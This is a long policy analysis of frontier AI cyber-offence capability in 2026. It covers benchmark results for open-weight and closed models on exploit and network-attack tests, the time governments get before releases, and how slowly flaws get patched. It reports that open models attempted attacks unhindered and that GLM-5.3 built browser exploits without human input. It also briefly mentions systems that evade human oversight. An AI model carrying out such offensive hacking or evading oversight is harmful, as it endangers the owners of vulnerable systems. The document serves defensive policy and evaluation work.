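UK AISI / CAISI (2026) tested models on ExploitBench, a set of 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code. Each task gives the model a flaw to turn into an exploit. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. But Kimi K3 never reached the most serious stage, running code of the attacker's choice, while the most capable closed models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. If Kimi K3 could reach that stage on more than about 7% of such flaws, it would have had less than a 5%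 chance of failing on all 41.

Kimi K3 did better on The Last Ones, reaching step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. Opus 4.6 got about as far as Kimi K3, so the lag on this test was a little over five months, shorter than GLM-5.2's.

Kimi K3 also completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, about 14 weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. One success in ten is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. If the rate is 10%, someone who tries ten times has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. A patient attacker with many poorly defended targets may therefore benefit substantially from an open model before it is nearly as reliable as the leading models.

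AISI and CAISI tested the closed models with safeguards switched off, while Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. So for someone using only the publicly available versions, the gap between them is smaller than the difference in scores. The non-profit SaferAI similarly found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks it was given, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

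Woodward and Rogoyski conclude from the assessment that the gap is real but narrowing. The network test supports this, but the exploit results suggest the gap may not have been closing on every skill. Kimi K3's overall score also comes from only one benchmark, so its margin of error is wide.

### Did an open-weight model match Mythos Preview by December?

If open-weight models lag by four to seven months, counted from 7 April 2026, one would match Mythos Preview between 7 August and 7 November. The table compares Mythos Preview's first published results with the best open-weight results in these evaluations.

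| Measure | Mythos Preview | Best open-weight result |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones, average steps | 22 of 32 | 17, Kimi K3, July |
| The Last Ones, complete attacks | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10, Kimi K3, July |
| Cyber ECI | 165 | 160, GLM-5.3, October |

On 23 October, six and a half months after the Mythos announcement, GLM-5.3 was still five points behind Mythos on the Cyber ECI and two points behind GPT-5.5. Mantell and Stewart caution that some of these scores come from only a few tests, so a two-point difference means little, but a five-point difference is harder to dismiss. The prediction was therefore too early, or at best right only at the very end of its range, and AISI's warning about jumps was justified.

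The remaining time to parity depends on how quickly open models improve. The closed frontier on the Cyber ECI rose from 157 in March to 171 in September. If open models climbed as fast from late October, they would gain the missing five points in about two months, by the end of 2026. At 14 points a year, the pace of the general index, they would gain them by early March 2027. These estimates are rough because the two indexes may not have the same scale and GLM-5.3 may have been several weeks old in October. They give a lag of roughly nine to 11 months, consistent with the guess of six to 18 months attributed to Anthropic's staff.

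An open model can be dangerous before it catches up with the frontier. In November, Epoch reported that GLM-5.3 had built working exploits for six recent versions of Firefox, for about $1,000 each and without human input. The model worked from patches that had not yet reached users. It could not do the same to Chrome, which is consistent with Kimi K3's failure in July. Bogaart and colleagues think that better prompting or a stronger model might succeed.

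This result shows that part of the capability that alarmed governments in April was available seven months later to anyone with $1,000 and some technical skill. It does not show that GLM-5.3 could find thousands of unknown flaws, as Anthropic says Mythos Preview did, because patches point to the flaws they fix.

### Can good tools replace a restricted model?

Some researchers think that weaker models with good tools can recover much of what a restricted model offers, so the lag between models is the wrong thing to track. In *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026) argue that offensive capability is a property of the whole system: the model, the software around it and the way the evaluator tests it. They consider restricting a model necessary but not sufficient.

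Their experiment used a tiny open-weight model with 1.2 billion parameters. They wrote a program of about 550 lines and planted nine flaws in it. Several copies of the model searched the code with help from conventional tools, which matched suspicious patterns, fed the program hand-made inputs and detected memory errors when it ran. Together, the model copies and tools found all nine flaws in about four minutes on a laptop.

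Riegler and colleagues then removed the hand-made parts and tested the same model again.

| Set-up | Flaws found |
|---|---|
| Model with all tools | 9 of 9 |
| Model alone, pointing to the flawed line | 2 of 9 |
| Model alone, making the program crash | 0 of 9 |

In the first row, conventional tools found nearly all of the nine flaws, and another part of the system had already found the one credited to the small model. The result therefore does not show a small model matching Mythos. Riegler and colleagues had also adjusted the system to these nine flaws over five versions, and they say the perfect score does not generalise. The experiment shows that when a whole system is tested, the model can be credited with work done by its tools, but it is weak evidence that tools can replace a frontier model.

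Stronger evidence comes from AgentFlow, a system that automatically searches for better software to put around a model. On a benchmark of 89 tasks, the same model scored from 20% to 80% depending on that software. AgentFlow used an open-weight model to find ten previously unknown flaws in a widely used browser, and the browser's maker confirmed all of them. This took 192 graphics processors running for seven days, so a state or a wealthy gang could repeat it more easily than a lone criminal.

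The usual reply, as with AISLE's test of small models, is that recognising a flaw is much easier than finding one. Suppose, for illustration, that a model flags a flawed function 80% of the time and a sound one 5% of the time. It would do well on a test that showed it only the flawed function. But if it searched a program with one flawed function among 10,000, it would raise about 500 false alarms, and fewer than one alarm in 600 would be real.

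The reply does not refute Riegler and colleagues' argument, because good tools can remove many false alarms, for instance by automatically checking whether an input crashes the program. But better models also help. The security firm XBOW found that Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer flaws than Opus 4.6, and 55% fewer when it could also read the source code, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. Kimi K3, a weaker model, could not produce a complete exploit on ExploitBench, even though every model there starts from a known flaw.

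Building good tools also takes expertise. On this view, restricting access works against the typical attacker, who cannot build such tools and can do little without a frontier model. Riegler and colleagues answer that the policy is aimed at states and organised criminals, who have the expertise, and that anyone can use a tool once somebody publishes it. Attackers were using ARTEX, for example, within weeks of its release.

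They also question how much time restricting a model gains, given that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview within weeks. Anthropic's decision alone did little to keep this level of skill out of commercial products. But criminals who want a model without safeguards must wait for an open-weight one, and on Epoch's measure none had matched Mythos Preview by late October. The delay was mostly because every frontier company kept its models' parameters private.

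The wait for open-weight models to catch up could get longer or shorter, because it depends on developers' decisions to publish as well as on their skill. Open-weight developers could keep their strongest models private, or a frontier company could publish one of its own. Zhang (2026) notes in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that government bodies recognise limits on open release as one of the strongest safeguards available but have no clear procedure for deciding when to impose them.

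## How much notice governments have had before release

An open-weight developer can publish a model without telling any government, but the leading American companies usually give some warning. For the two models that caused the most alarm in 2026, the public warnings came 63 and 27 days before release. Some governments knew earlier, but others could not test the models until after release.

### Mythos, from the first warning to European tests

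Anthropic never made Mythos Preview generally available, so the table counts back from 9 June 2026, when the company released Claude Fable 5, a public model of the same class with strong safeguards.

| Event | Date in 2026 | Days before Fable 5's release |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic warns American officials | By about 10 March | At least 91 |
| Draft announcement leaks to Fortune | March | 70 to 100 |
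| Anthropic announces Mythos Preview | 7 April | 63 |
| AISI publishes its test results | 13 April | 57 |
| British government writes to business leaders | 15 April | 55 |
| Commission confirms a technical briefing | 4 May | 36 |
| Anthropic offers access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | Late May | About 9 to 19 |
| Commission confirms that ENISA is testing Mythos 5 | 10 September | 93 days after |

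The leak gave every government some accidental notice. A ministry that followed the news could have started asking questions one to five weeks before the announcement, although its only evidence would have been a company's draft claims.

Britain's business secretary, Liz Kendall, wrote in the letter of 15 April that Mythos was "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any model AISI had assessed before, according to Computer Weekly's *UK businesses must face up to AI threat, says government*. She added that OpenAI had expanded its cyber programme the night before and that the government expected more companies to follow. Regnier's "not one off" remark came about seven weeks later.

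The Commission learned much less. Denuit's *European Commission is in contact with American artificial intelligence company Anthropic* reports that the Commission's talks with Anthropic also covered access for European firms, particularly banks. On 6 May Lucilla Sioli, director of the AI Office, told members of the European Parliament that the talks had not led to access to the model. LaCasse's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports that she also expected other models to have similar capabilities soon.

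Anthropic's offer in late May led to months of bargaining over what kind of access ENISA would get. Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) reports that the White House complicated the talks by restricting foreign access to Mythos and Fable, and that the final deal excluded the newest version, Mythos 5.1. The Commission had heard Anthropic's account five weeks before Fable 5's release, but its own agency, ENISA, could not check that account until after the release.

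The US government had the longest notice, at least three months, but the order that led Anthropic to disable its most advanced models did not come until three days after Fable 5's release.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI wrote on 7 August 2026 that it "cannot rule out" that its unreleased model Astra would reach Critical, the top level on its scale of cyber risk. On 1 September it confirmed that Astra had reached that level, and on 3 September it began giving customers access. The August warning gave governments 27 days' notice before the rollout, when they would have had two if OpenAI had waited for a firm result.

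ENISA received Astra about a week after the launch, according to Punto Informatico's *L'Europa mette alla prova Mythos 5 e GPT-6 Astra*. The wait was much shorter than for Mythos, but still too long for ENISA to influence the release. OpenAI had been courting the Commission since May, when George Osborne, a former British finance minister who led its talks with European governments, wrote to offer access to an earlier model.

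Public notice for Astra was less than half as long as for Mythos, but two cases are too few to show a trend. Both companies chose when to give notice. Anthropic's notice was long mainly because it held back its model while it worked on safeguards, and another company might have released the model immediately.

### Voluntary testing in Britain and the United States

AISI tests models before release because developers let it. Farrell explains that it built its expertise partly by paying technical specialists double the normal civil service salary. The testing gives developers a skilled outside check and the British government an early look at upcoming models.

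Developers or another government can also end this arrangement. AISI was one of the first organisations outside the US to test the original Mythos, but a person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the institute did not receive Mythos 5.1. A month later, on 12 October, the British government announced that AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models after work with developers and the US government. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) does not name the models, so it is unclear whether they included Mythos 5.1.

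American testing also began with voluntary agreements. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, arranged to receive major new models from OpenAI and Anthropic before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that these agreements did not cover every frontier company or require anyone to publish the results.

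The American testing centre, CAISI, has since become weaker. It assessed Kimi K3 with AISI in July, but by August Congress was asking why it had stopped publishing. In November, Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported that the centre, now called CAISSI, had no permanent leader and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Two former officials said the government had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear political interference, while others think being closer to the president could bring more money and influence.

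### Developers' thresholds and limited release

How much notice governments get also depends on when a company decides a capability is serious enough to announce. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 defines two levels of cyber risk. A model reaches High if it removes a bottleneck that limits attacks, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets. It reaches Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

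Under OpenAI's framework, a model rated High needs adequate safeguards before release, while one rated Critical also needs them during development. If OpenAI applies the framework properly, the safeguards on a Critical model should therefore protect against theft and accidents even if the company never releases it.

These levels describe what a model can do in the real world, but the company has to infer this from tests. OpenAI's phrase "cannot rule out" reflects this uncertainty. Society for Computers & Law's *Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* reports that developers told British MPs they would not release unsafe models, but that companies use different thresholds and judge for themselves whether their models meet them.

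A limited release gives defenders access to a model before the public has it. Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic's partners may use Mythos only for defence. Anthropic supported the work with up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations. According to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Anthropic Mythos*, the project found more than 10,000 critical flaws in one month, and Anthropic later allowed partners to share findings with regulators and other outsiders. Governments without access could then learn some of the findings from partners.

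OpenAI chose to give wider access, expanding its Trusted Access for Cyber programme on 14 April. That week it also announced GPT-5.4-Cyber, which Farrell describes as similar to Mythos in capability and far less restricted. Wider access helps more defenders, but the developer must also vet more users and protect more accounts from theft.

### What EU law requires, and when

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and therefore poses systemic risk, if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting this condition, or of learning that it will.

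Developers plan large training runs in advance, so they should usually know before training begins that a model will cross the 10^25 FLOP threshold. Even a developer that waited until it crossed the threshold would often give early notice. Suppose a developer trains a model with 5 × 10^26 FLOP at a steady rate for 100 days (an invented length). It crosses the threshold on day 2 and must notify the Commission within two weeks, by day 16, which is 84 days before training ends. If the total were 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, it would cross on day 91, and the two-week deadline would fall after training ends. The duty to notify once the developer knows it will cross the threshold matters most for such smaller models.

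A notification gives notice that a large model is coming but includes no information about whether it can hack. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that 40 models will pass the threshold in 2027, about one every nine days, although not all will reach the EU market. DeepSeek-V4-Pro appears to be below the threshold. The Commission can still designate such a model because of its capabilities, but it must first find out about them.

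The Code of Practice, which companies sign voluntarily to show that they comply with the Act, requires more useful information. Signatories must estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level their existing models have reached. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and must explain their assumptions. Of the EU duties, only this one directly requires a forecast of capability.

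Signatories must also assess a model's risks before they place it on the market. *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, an analysis by the law firm CMS, interprets the Code as requiring a complete assessment two weeks before that. But a signatory does not have to give the AI Office its report until it places the model on the market, and may sometimes send the full version later. The company can therefore know the result two weeks before the regulator does.

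| Stage | Duty or power | What the Commission can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Before training ends, in most cases | Notification of training compute (Act) | A large model is coming |
| Before training ends | Forecast of the next risk level (Code) | When the developer expects a more dangerous model |
| Before release | Full risk assessment (Code) | Nothing necessarily, until the report arrives |
| At release | Report on the model (Code) | The developer's results and its reasons for release |
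| After release | Incident reports, information requests and evaluations (Act) | What went wrong, and what the Commission's own tests find |

Even the early duties depend on a link to the EU market. Farrell argues that the Act applies from the start of training if a company plans to sell the model there. This would probably include the Mythos class, which Anthropic hoped to sell eventually. CMS is less sure that the Act covers a model that the developer blocks in Europe but that somebody elsewhere uses to attack European computers. A developer can also delay its European launch, which would let it avoid some legal duties even though people elsewhere could still use the model to attack Europeans.

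Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, including for refusing access to a model for an evaluation. Regnier had promised in May that the Commission would use these powers to obtain Mythos if necessary. ENISA's access became public 39 days after the powers took effect, but Regnier credited "constructive engagement" with Anthropic. The threat of a fine may have helped, and so may the White House's decision to ease its restrictions before then.

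Under the Act, the developer of a general-purpose model with systemic risk must assess the model, but can then release it without waiting for the Commission to agree. Farrell proposes that the EU require approval before release, as it does for medicines.

### American measures from June to December 2026

President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June that aims to give the US government access to frontier AI models before anyone else outside the companies that develop them. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) sets out the process.

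1. Officials build a classified test of hacking skill, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, decides which models count as "covered frontier models".
2. A developer can ask whether a model still in development qualifies.
3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
4. The government and the developer choose those partners together.

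The order expressly rules out using this process to create a compulsory licence. Thirty days is also a maximum, so a developer could take part and give the government only a day. But the period ends when trusted partners receive the model, which may be long before the public does, so the government can get more notice than the 30 days before public release described in JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026). Anthropic's partners had Mythos Preview 63 days before Fable 5 came out, so a full 30-day review before they received it would have given the government 93 days.

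An earlier draft of the executive order allowed 90 days for review. The White House postponed signing it on 21 May because of concerns about American competitiveness, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR, calls the shorter voluntary review "a workable starting point". Don Beyer, a Democratic congressman, objected that companies could still release powerful models without a review.

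The government finished the detailed framework by its 1 August deadline. However, it would not disclose the contents, who had seen them or when companies would start using the framework, Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. The text was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration later declined to give key documents to a non-profit, despite a September agreement that followed a lawsuit.

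Keeping the test questions secret makes sense because developers could otherwise train their models on them, but that does not explain why the public cannot know how long reviews last or which companies take part. Without those facts, outsiders cannot judge whether the order has increased notice.

US officials met six companies on 3 December to discuss a separate voluntary accord. The companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month and to have minimum internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). None of the milestones the White House announced requires a company to tell the government about a new model before release.

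### British proposals from October to December 2026

On 12 October, British ministers said they would examine how companies should report serious AI incidents and near misses, and AI minister Kanishka Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary". The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was then in the House of Lords according to *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* (Woollacott, 2026), would require essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours. This should help officials learn of attacks sooner, but it would not tell them about a model that nobody has used yet.

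The parliamentary Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, found that voluntary cooperation guarantees neither access to models before release nor any action if AISI and a company disagree about a model's safety. The committee called for a new law and a regulator separate from AISI, with powers to demand independent checks, pause risky training and delay or ban a release.

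Separating the two bodies would let AISI keep working closely with developers while the regulator enforced the law. Companies might still be more careful about what they show AISI, because a bad result could then stop a release. A legal right of access would matter most for developers that already prefer not to work with AISI, although British law has limited reach over companies based in the US and China.

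10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* reports that on 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for international agreement that developers should be open about risks and that independent experts should be able to check how developers manage them. He also asked companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with evaluation. The governor of the Bank of England had also called for more international cooperation on testing, according to Cyprus Mail's *Burnham to highlight ‘huge risks’ of frontier AI* (2026).

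Burnham hopes to secure the agreement at the G20 summit on 27 and 28 November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards*. By the stricter count of Epoch's records, about four clearly stronger models will have appeared by then. Britain will still depend on developers' goodwill, and at times on the US government's permission, for notice before a release until Parliament passes a law or other countries agree to binding rules.

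### Does pre-release review cost more than it gains?

*It delays defenders.* If a government holds a model for 30 days before trusted partners receive it, they lose 30 days in which to find and fix flaws. At the pace Techzine reports for Project Glasswing, that means finding more than 10,000 critical flaws a month later. The loss matters because defenders are trying to finish before attackers have a similar model:

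head start = date attackers get a comparable model − date defenders get the model

Open-weight models will probably match Mythos Preview nine to 11 months after its announcement. A 30-day review would use up about a tenth of that head start, and the 90 days in the earlier American draft would use up between a quarter and a third. Less of the head start would be lost if the review also delayed attackers, for instance because imitators cannot train on an unreleased model's answers. The loss would shrink further if trusted partners could start work while the government was still testing. The American order gives the government access first, which seems a poor choice when the partners can fix the software.

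Delaying a release also hurts developers commercially. The median time before Epoch's capability record changes hands is 49 days, so a company that waited 30 days when its rivals did not would lose much of its time in the lead. With a 90-day review, a rival would often overtake the model before it was released. This is a good argument against long voluntary reviews, which penalise the companies that cooperate. It is much weaker against a short review that is compulsory for all developers in a country, though that would still favour foreign developers it didn't cover.

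*It concentrates access in a few firms and countries.* ENISA waited more than five months for access to Mythos. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the American order for having no published criteria for choosing trusted partners. A company that receives a model early gains an advantage over its competitors, so unclear rules make favouritism more likely.

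A small group is easier to monitor, and everyone benefits when Microsoft or Apple patches a flaw in its software. But those patches cannot fix the leaked passwords and badly configured systems that tools like ARTEX mostly exploit, so defenders outside the group still need some access of their own, or at least the findings of those who have it. The Congressional Research Service also warns that collecting details of sensitive models in federal systems may attract attackers.

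Giving governments early notice produces false alarms, and officials who hear every few months that a model may be dangerous may stop listening. Hans de Vries, a former member of ENISA's management board, told members of the European Parliament in May that frontier AI was not "security's doomsday", partly because companies were already using weaker models to fix their own software, though he still expected a few painful years.

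So far the two main warnings have held up reasonably well. AISI's tests supported Anthropic's claim about Mythos Preview, and OpenAI confirmed its own suspicion about Astra within a month. Two famous cases cannot show how often such warnings are wrong. But a false alarm does little harm if it leads only to modest measures, such as testing the model and warning the operators of essential services.

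Developers set their own thresholds and rate their own models, which gives them a conflict of interest. They also usually have the best information, because they can test a model during training, when no outsider has access. Giving the whole task to a government agency would still leave one body's judgement unchecked. The Federation of American Scientists notes that under the American order the NSA both sets the threshold and decides which models cross it. The federation wants the assessments checked by publicly funded research centres that do not depend on developers' money. These checks would take extra time, but the centres already have secure facilities and qualified staff.

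Independent checks matter most when a developer rates its model below the threshold, because governments may get no notice if that rating is wrong.

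## How long governments and defenders need to prepare

Even long notice helps a government only with measures it can finish in time. Preparation times range from hours to years, and a measure that takes days to carry out may first need months of preparation.

### Hours to weeks: warnings, isolation and emergency patches

A warning is the quickest measure. Eight days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, British ministers wrote to business leaders, telling them to plan for frontier models' capabilities to rise rapidly over the next year. The letter took little effort and would have done little harm if progress had stalled, but it protected only the firms that acted on it.

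Isolating systems can be even faster. The Department for Work and Pensions took systems offline when it detected the attack of November 2026. In December the NCSC advised organisations to remove internet access from any system that does not need it, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Unplugging a server takes minutes, but finding out which servers are exposed, who owns them and what will stop working without them can take much longer.

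Emergency patching takes days if the organisation is ready for it. On 10 June 2026 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which directs the cyber defence of US civilian agencies, set new patching deadlines, partly because of AI. CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* lists four criteria:

- anyone can reach the affected system from the internet
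- attackers can fully automate the attack
- the flaw lets them take control of the system
- somebody is already exploiting it

An agency has three days to fix a flaw that meets all four criteria, and must also check whether attackers have already got in. To make time for these urgent fixes, CISA lets agencies postpone others. At one large agency it studied, 1% of flaws fell under the three-day deadline and 60% could wait for the next system upgrade.

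Tod Beardsley, who used to run CISA's list of known exploited flaws, expected three-day deadlines to be frequent and doubted that more than a hundred agencies could meet them. The legal alert *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* says the deadline is "extremely aggressive" and assumes that a patch or other remedy already exists.

CISA gave agencies 180 days, until 7 December 2026, to start meeting the deadlines. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for the US government, set the same date for its matching rules. This left about six months to prepare for patching within three days. By the time that period ended, the NCSC was already advising organisations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours rather than days.

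### How long patching takes now

Most organisations are far from either target. Verizon's 2026 data breach report found that the median time to fully fix a flaw rose from 32 days to 43 in 2025, according to SecurityWeek. Organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on CISA's list, down from 38% a year earlier. The 43-day median presumably covers only those fixed flaws, so the typical flaw on the list probably stays open longer.

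This slowdown came as the median organisation had about 50% more of these flaws to fix than the year before. Mythos did not cause the slowdown. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) notes that the incidents in the report date from November 2024 to October 2025, before Mythos was announced.

The security firm Qualys, which contributed data to Verizon's report, gives a seemingly much better figure, a median of nine days from detecting a flaw to closing it (Abbasi, 2026, *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*). These data appear to count each affected machine separately, but an organisation has fully fixed a flaw only when it has patched every affected machine. About 9% of Abbasi's cases stay open with no fix expected. If an organisation has 14 affected machines, and each independently has a 91% chance of being patched, the chance that all 14 are patched is only 27%. Most organisations can therefore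 remain open to attack even when most machines are patched promptly.

The number of cases in Qualys's data grew by 78% in a year, to 527 million. The share still open after 28 days rose from 27% to 35%, although organisations closed more cases than ever. Defenders were therefore falling behind before Mythos-class models added to their workload. Abbasi concludes that no extra staff or tools will close the gap and that organisations must automate the work. Qualys has a commercial interest in this conclusion, and its data do not measure how well automation would work.

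### Glasswing found flaws much faster than anyone fixed them

Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic has been using its models to look for flaws in open-source software. The company publishes how many flaws it has reported and how many maintainers have fixed. The May figures in the table come from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), and the November figures come from Anthropic (2026).

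| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Projects with reported flaws | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws patched | 6% | 12% |

The share is low partly because many of the reports were recent in November. But even if all 629 patches had fixed flaws reported by 22 May, only about 39% of those flaws would have been patched after more than five months. The true figure could be somewhat higher, because Anthropic later removed duplicates from its totals and may miss fixes that maintainers release without announcing them.

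Between the two dates, maintainers patched about 23 flaws a week while Anthropic's total of reported flaws grew by about 149 a week. At that rate of patching, the remaining 4,458 would take almost four years to fix. That estimate is probably too pessimistic, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without an outside check, and some will turn out to be false alarms or flaws that maintainers see no need to fix. The backlog awaiting review is even larger, since outside security firms had reviewed only 6,376 of the 37,966 possible flaws that Anthropic's models had produced by November.

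Anthropic said in May that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. That average can only include flaws that had been patched, so it leaves out the slowest ones. The company also reported that some maintainers, often volunteers, had asked it to slow down. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* says that floods of reports have forced some bug-reporting programmes to close, including one run by the makers of the widely used tool cURL.

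Outsiders have questioned the figures. Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, found something "fishy" in them and objected to Anthropic's refusal to release details. About five months into the project, Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted 202 fixed flaws in the company's detailed ledger, while its dashboard showed 421. Among the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3%. The discrepancies are a good reason to distrust the exact totals, and the ratings suggest that fewer of the unpatched flaws are urgent than Anthropic's early announcements implied. But the discrepancies do not weaken the main finding, since the lower count would make the share of fixed flaws even smaller.

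Companies that fix their own code are much faster. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, and Anthropic's business customers used another of its models to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. These flaws may have been easier to fix, but the companies also had paid staff and didn't need to negotiate with anyone.

After a maintainer writes a patch, users still have to install it. Adding Anthropic's figure of two weeks for writing a patch to Verizon's 43 days for installing it gives 57 days from report to protection. This estimate is rough and optimistic because both figures exclude flaws that have not been fully fixed.

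### Months: scanning code, gaining access and reporting incidents

A government can do a lot in a short time to secure code it controls. The Cabinet Office announced on 12 October 2026 that two British pilot programmes had helped to find and fix more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities across government systems.

The Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes the first pilot. Teams from nine government organisations met weekly for a month and used frontier models to scan code that the government had already published. They produced 407 findings for £13,000 in tokens, about £32 each before staff time. Some of the flaws would have let an attacker bypass a login or run code remotely. The departments fixed all the critical weaknesses and found no sign that anyone had exploited any of the flaws.

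The 407 findings are of all kinds, including some that other protections already covered, so neither this number nor the total of 1,000 measures how many break-ins the pilots prevented. Because the code was already public, the teams could show it to an AI company with little further review. The centre plans to extend the work to private code, which will probably take longer to clear for sharing.

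The teams found that how they organised the work mattered more than which model they used. One team put the model's findings through six stages, each challenging the one before, and a person then checked every result. If the same is true for other governments, they can start scanning with models already on sale. ENISA's long wait for Mythos would then matter less for scanning than for judging how dangerous the newest models are. Mythos would still find some flaws that other models miss, as XBOW's tests showed.

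Getting access to a model can itself take months, more than five in ENISA's case. The Commission's action plan includes a blueprint for access to advanced models, which could shorten the next negotiation if developers and the White House accept its terms.

Incident reporting can begin within months once a legal basis exists. New reporting duties under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act took effect on 11 September 2026, according to the European Commission's *New EU plan to address the risks and opportunities of advanced AI* (2026). In October Britain was still planning its response to a major incident involving AI agents. The Cabinet Office expects that such an incident could unfold faster and spread wider than the emergencies governments normally prepare for. Exercises have to wait for that plan, so they are also some months away.

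### Years: laws, institutions and old systems

The EU's action plan of 7 July 2026 includes measures that need very different preparation times. It urges organisations to start using available AI, including open-source models, to find and fix flaws, which they can do immediately. The planned evaluation capacity will not operate until 2027. The European Commission also wants a secure platform for testing AI in simulated environments and a competition to encourage European products, but its announcement gives no dates for either.

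Euronews' *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models* (2026) describes the plan as mostly recommendations and notes that it relies on negotiated access to American models. The criticism is fair, though recommendations are faster to issue than laws. The binding requirements come mainly from laws the EU passed before Mythos. The most important for software is the Cyber Resilience Act, which requires hardware and software makers to design their products securely. It will apply in full by the end of 2027, about 20 months after the Mythos announcement. If the EU had only begun drafting it in April 2026, European buyers would have had to wait much longer for its protections.

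Britain's practical work moved faster than its legislation. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill was already in Parliament when ministers wrote to business leaders in April, and it was still there in October. The government then began considering whether to strengthen it against new AI risks, including autonomous systems that evade human oversight. Adding provisions could delay the bill, but a separate one would probably take even longer. Meanwhile, the government also relied on voluntary action. More than 60 organisations signed its Cyber Resilience Pledge in July, according to ICAEW's *Cyber roundup*.

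British financial regulators avoided the delay by making no new rules. In May 2026 the Bank of England, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Treasury told firms that frontier models already exceeded the cyber abilities of a skilled practitioner. *The Bank, FCA and HM Treasury joint statement on Frontier AI models* asks firms to fix flaws faster and at greater scale, and to consider the danger from systems that their makers no longer support. According to a footnote, the statement introduces no new expectations.

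By September the regulators had asked firms about their progress. According to Mondaq's summary of an FCA review and a Bank of England article, both published on 2 September, firms were finding flaws faster than they could fix them, and some worried that speeding up repairs would disrupt their services. The regulators again set no new rules. Their September publications are more useful than the May statement because they identify fixing flaws as the step that is holding firms back.

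The FCA's review also raises a problem for the American deadlines, because frontier models can combine several minor flaws into one serious attack. An agency that leaves 60% of its flaws until the next upgrade may therefore leave open the ones an attacker needs. Agencies can't realistically fix everything at once, so they would do better to look for dangerous combinations among the flaws they plan to postpone.

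Old systems are harder to protect because patches for them may not exist. In Sky News' *UK's top cybersecurity chief warns against AI threats amid Anthropic's new Mythos* (2026), Richard Horne of the NCSC warns that AI will expose obsolete technology that organisations cannot update. In December the NCSC advised taking such systems offline if nobody can scan, patch or monitor them properly. That works for a forgotten server, but a system that pays pensions has to keep running, so its owner must protect it by other means until a replacement is ready. Replacing a large system can easily take years, because the owner has to move the records, rebuild the links to other systems and test everything before switching over.

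### Which measures need a forecast

A government can wait for a dangerous model to appear if it can prepare the defence before attackers in general obtain the same capability. Otherwise it must start earlier, relying on a forecast:

warning needed before release = preparation time − time from release to wide availability

If the result is zero or less, the government can safely start preparing on the day of release. For a model like Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced but did not release, the count starts from the announcement.

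The table uses three possible times to wide availability: three weeks, four months and seven months. OpenAI took about three weeks to match Mythos Preview with a public model, and AISI's estimate for open-weight models ranges from four to seven months. The preparation times come from the cases above, except the three years for the old system, which is an assumption. The figure for the evaluation centre includes the three months the Commission spent on its plan.

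| Measure | Preparation time | Warning needed if 3 weeks | If 4 months | If 7 months |
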